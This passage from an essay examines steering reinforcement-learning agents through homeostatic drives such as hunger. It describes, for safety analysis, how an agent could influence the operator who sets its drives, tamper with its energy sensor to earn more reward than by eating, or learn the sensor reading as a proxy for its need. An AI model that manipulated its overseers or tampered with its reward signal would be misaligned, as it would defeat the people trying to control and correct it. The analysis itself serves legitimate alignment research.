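If an agent responds to its drive, whoever sets the drive can influence what the agent does. Millidge sees this as an opportunity. In *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL*, he argues that a simple controller can redirect a trained agent. His evidence is the hypothalamus, a small brain region that uses fairly simple feedback loops to steer a much larger and more complex learning system. These loops are far older than the neocortex, which suggests to him that their algorithms are simple.

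Engineers could build what Millidge calls "value programs" around a trained agent. Such a program might limit how hard the agent pursues an objective, correct a reward that turned out to be wrong, or stop the agent from acting when it is very uncertain about its reward. He considers the evidence for this kind of control in large systems speculative.

He hopes that policies for different rewards can be blended smoothly. Mathematical work by Emo Todorov and others suggests this is possible for a restricted class of problems. A commenter replies that a driver at an intersection may want to turn left or right, but not at an angle in between. Similarly, an agent equally hungry and thirsty in the middle of the corridor shouldn't average the two directions and stand still. The commenter suggests that the agent pick one plan at random and stay with it, which requires memory.

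Another commenter, evidently Seth Herd, doubts that flexible goals help with control at all. *Neural Mechanisms of Human Decision-Making* (Herd, Krueger and colleagues, 2021), which the commenter calls "my paper", presents a neural network model that Herd says receives the current reward function as an input, much as Millidge wants. But he argues that being able to change an agent's goal is useful only while someone remains in control of the agent. Once it becomes autonomous, which he expects of any AI at or above human level, it will do whatever it wants, and having more complicated wants doesn't make it safer.

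Millidge replies that people are exceptionally well aligned with their basic bodily needs, and that they rarely ignore these needs and find it extremely hard to do so. He thinks people follow moral ideals less reliably because the hypothalamus has no direct drives for them. Simple control loops can therefore be very effective, even when the system they control is far more complex.

This answers the worry that a capable agent would ignore its drives, but not Herd's point about who controls them. A person's hunger responds to their own body, and nobody else controls it. If an operator could make an agent hungry at will, the agent might learn to predict the operator's actions and try to influence them.

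*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* formalises a related problem, in which an agent influences the process that determines its reward function. The paper calls such a process *unriggable* if the agent can't steer it towards a reward that is easier to earn. For example, an operator might watch an agent and then decide whether to send it for food or water. If food is easier to reach, the agent could benefit from influencing the operator to choose food. Drawing drives independently of the agent's behaviour avoids this incentive during training, but an operator who responds to the agent after training could bring it back.

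A more cooperative approach is to make an agent's needs easy to meet. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* proposes that developers consider satisfying an AI system's unintended preferences when this takes few resources, if they haven't caught the system behaving dangerously. Refusing could needlessly turn a cooperative relationship into an adversarial one. Similarly, developers could give an agent with a drive a reliable supply of whatever it needs, so that it gains little by getting around its operators.

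### Satisfying the signal instead of the need

An agent can also reduce its hunger signal without getting food. Millidge says that when people fight their bodily control loops, they usually trick the loop instead of resisting the desire. His examples are people with bulimia, who satisfy some of their hunger while absorbing few calories, and the possibly apocryphal Roman banqueters who vomited to make room for more food. He also suspects that many people would remove the loops if they could, to enjoy pleasure without building up a tolerance.

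For an artificial agent, suppose the true energy level is $h$ and its sensor reads

$$\hat h = h + e$$

where $e$ is the sensor's error. In the earlier example with a set point of 10, an agent with an energy of 4 could eat three meals for a discounted total reward of 34.04. If the trainer calculates reward from the sensor reading, changing the reading from 4 to 10 earns 36 at once. The agent does better by tampering with the sensor than by eating, and then runs out of energy while its sensor shows that it is full.

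Even when reward is calculated from the true energy level, the agent may learn to maintain the sensor reading instead of its energy. If the sensor is accurate throughout training, "keep the reading at 10" and "keep energy at 10" earn exactly the same reward. The reading is then a proxy for the need, just as the blue wall was a proxy for food. Sampling more hunger levels doesn't separate the two, because the reading changes along with the energy. The trainer would have to include episodes with a faulty sensor and give the agent some other evidence of its true energy, such as weaker motors when power is low.

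Real needs can also keep an agent from rewarding itself with imagined success. In the discussion under *Human preferences as RL critic values*, the essay's author argues that someone who spends the afternoon daydreaming about fresh meat will be very hungry by evening, and can learn from this that something went wrong. Another participant doubts that a system free to attach value to any idea would work, because it could short-circuit too easily, and thinks it would need a strong grounding in basic survival. Hunger works as a check only if the agent can't change the hunger signal just by thinking or by adjusting a sensor.

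### Fixed and unfamiliar drive levels

The effect of holding a drive constant after training depends on whether it stayed constant during training. The simulated drivers trained with varied reward weights had the same weights throughout each episode, so a permanent "careful" setting within the trained range resembles what they experienced in training. In Yoshida's task, the energy reading rises by 0.07 when the agent eats and falls by 0.05 when it doesn't, so a reading that never changes is unlike anything in training.

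If the energy reading sticks at a low level, the agent may keep eating. Starting from the set point, 15 successful meals in a row would push its true energy past the upper limit and kill it. If the reading sticks at a high level, the agent may rest until it starves. In both cases, the agent also loses the feedback it used to detect when the food had moved. Yoshida tested neither fault.

An operator might also hold a need constant on purpose, for instance by keeping an agent hungry so that it never stops collecting food. That would remove the feedback loop Millidge relies on to stop an agent from pursuing one goal too far.

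A drive can also go beyond the range used in training. Yoshida's agents never had to act with an energy below −1, because the episode ended there, so training didn't determine what they would do at −3. Such an agent might become incompetent, or it might competently pursue the wrong target. In the Heist network, pushing internal activations outside their normal range made the agent go to a different key, though it still navigated well.

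One precaution is to limit the signal the network receives to a minimum of −1, even when the true level is lower. The agent then acts as it did at its hungriest in training. But if its energy is at −3 and its hydration at −1.5, both signals are −1, and the agent can't tell which need is more urgent. A trainer who expects such emergencies would do better to include them in training, with rewards scaled so that one extreme need doesn't outweigh all the others.
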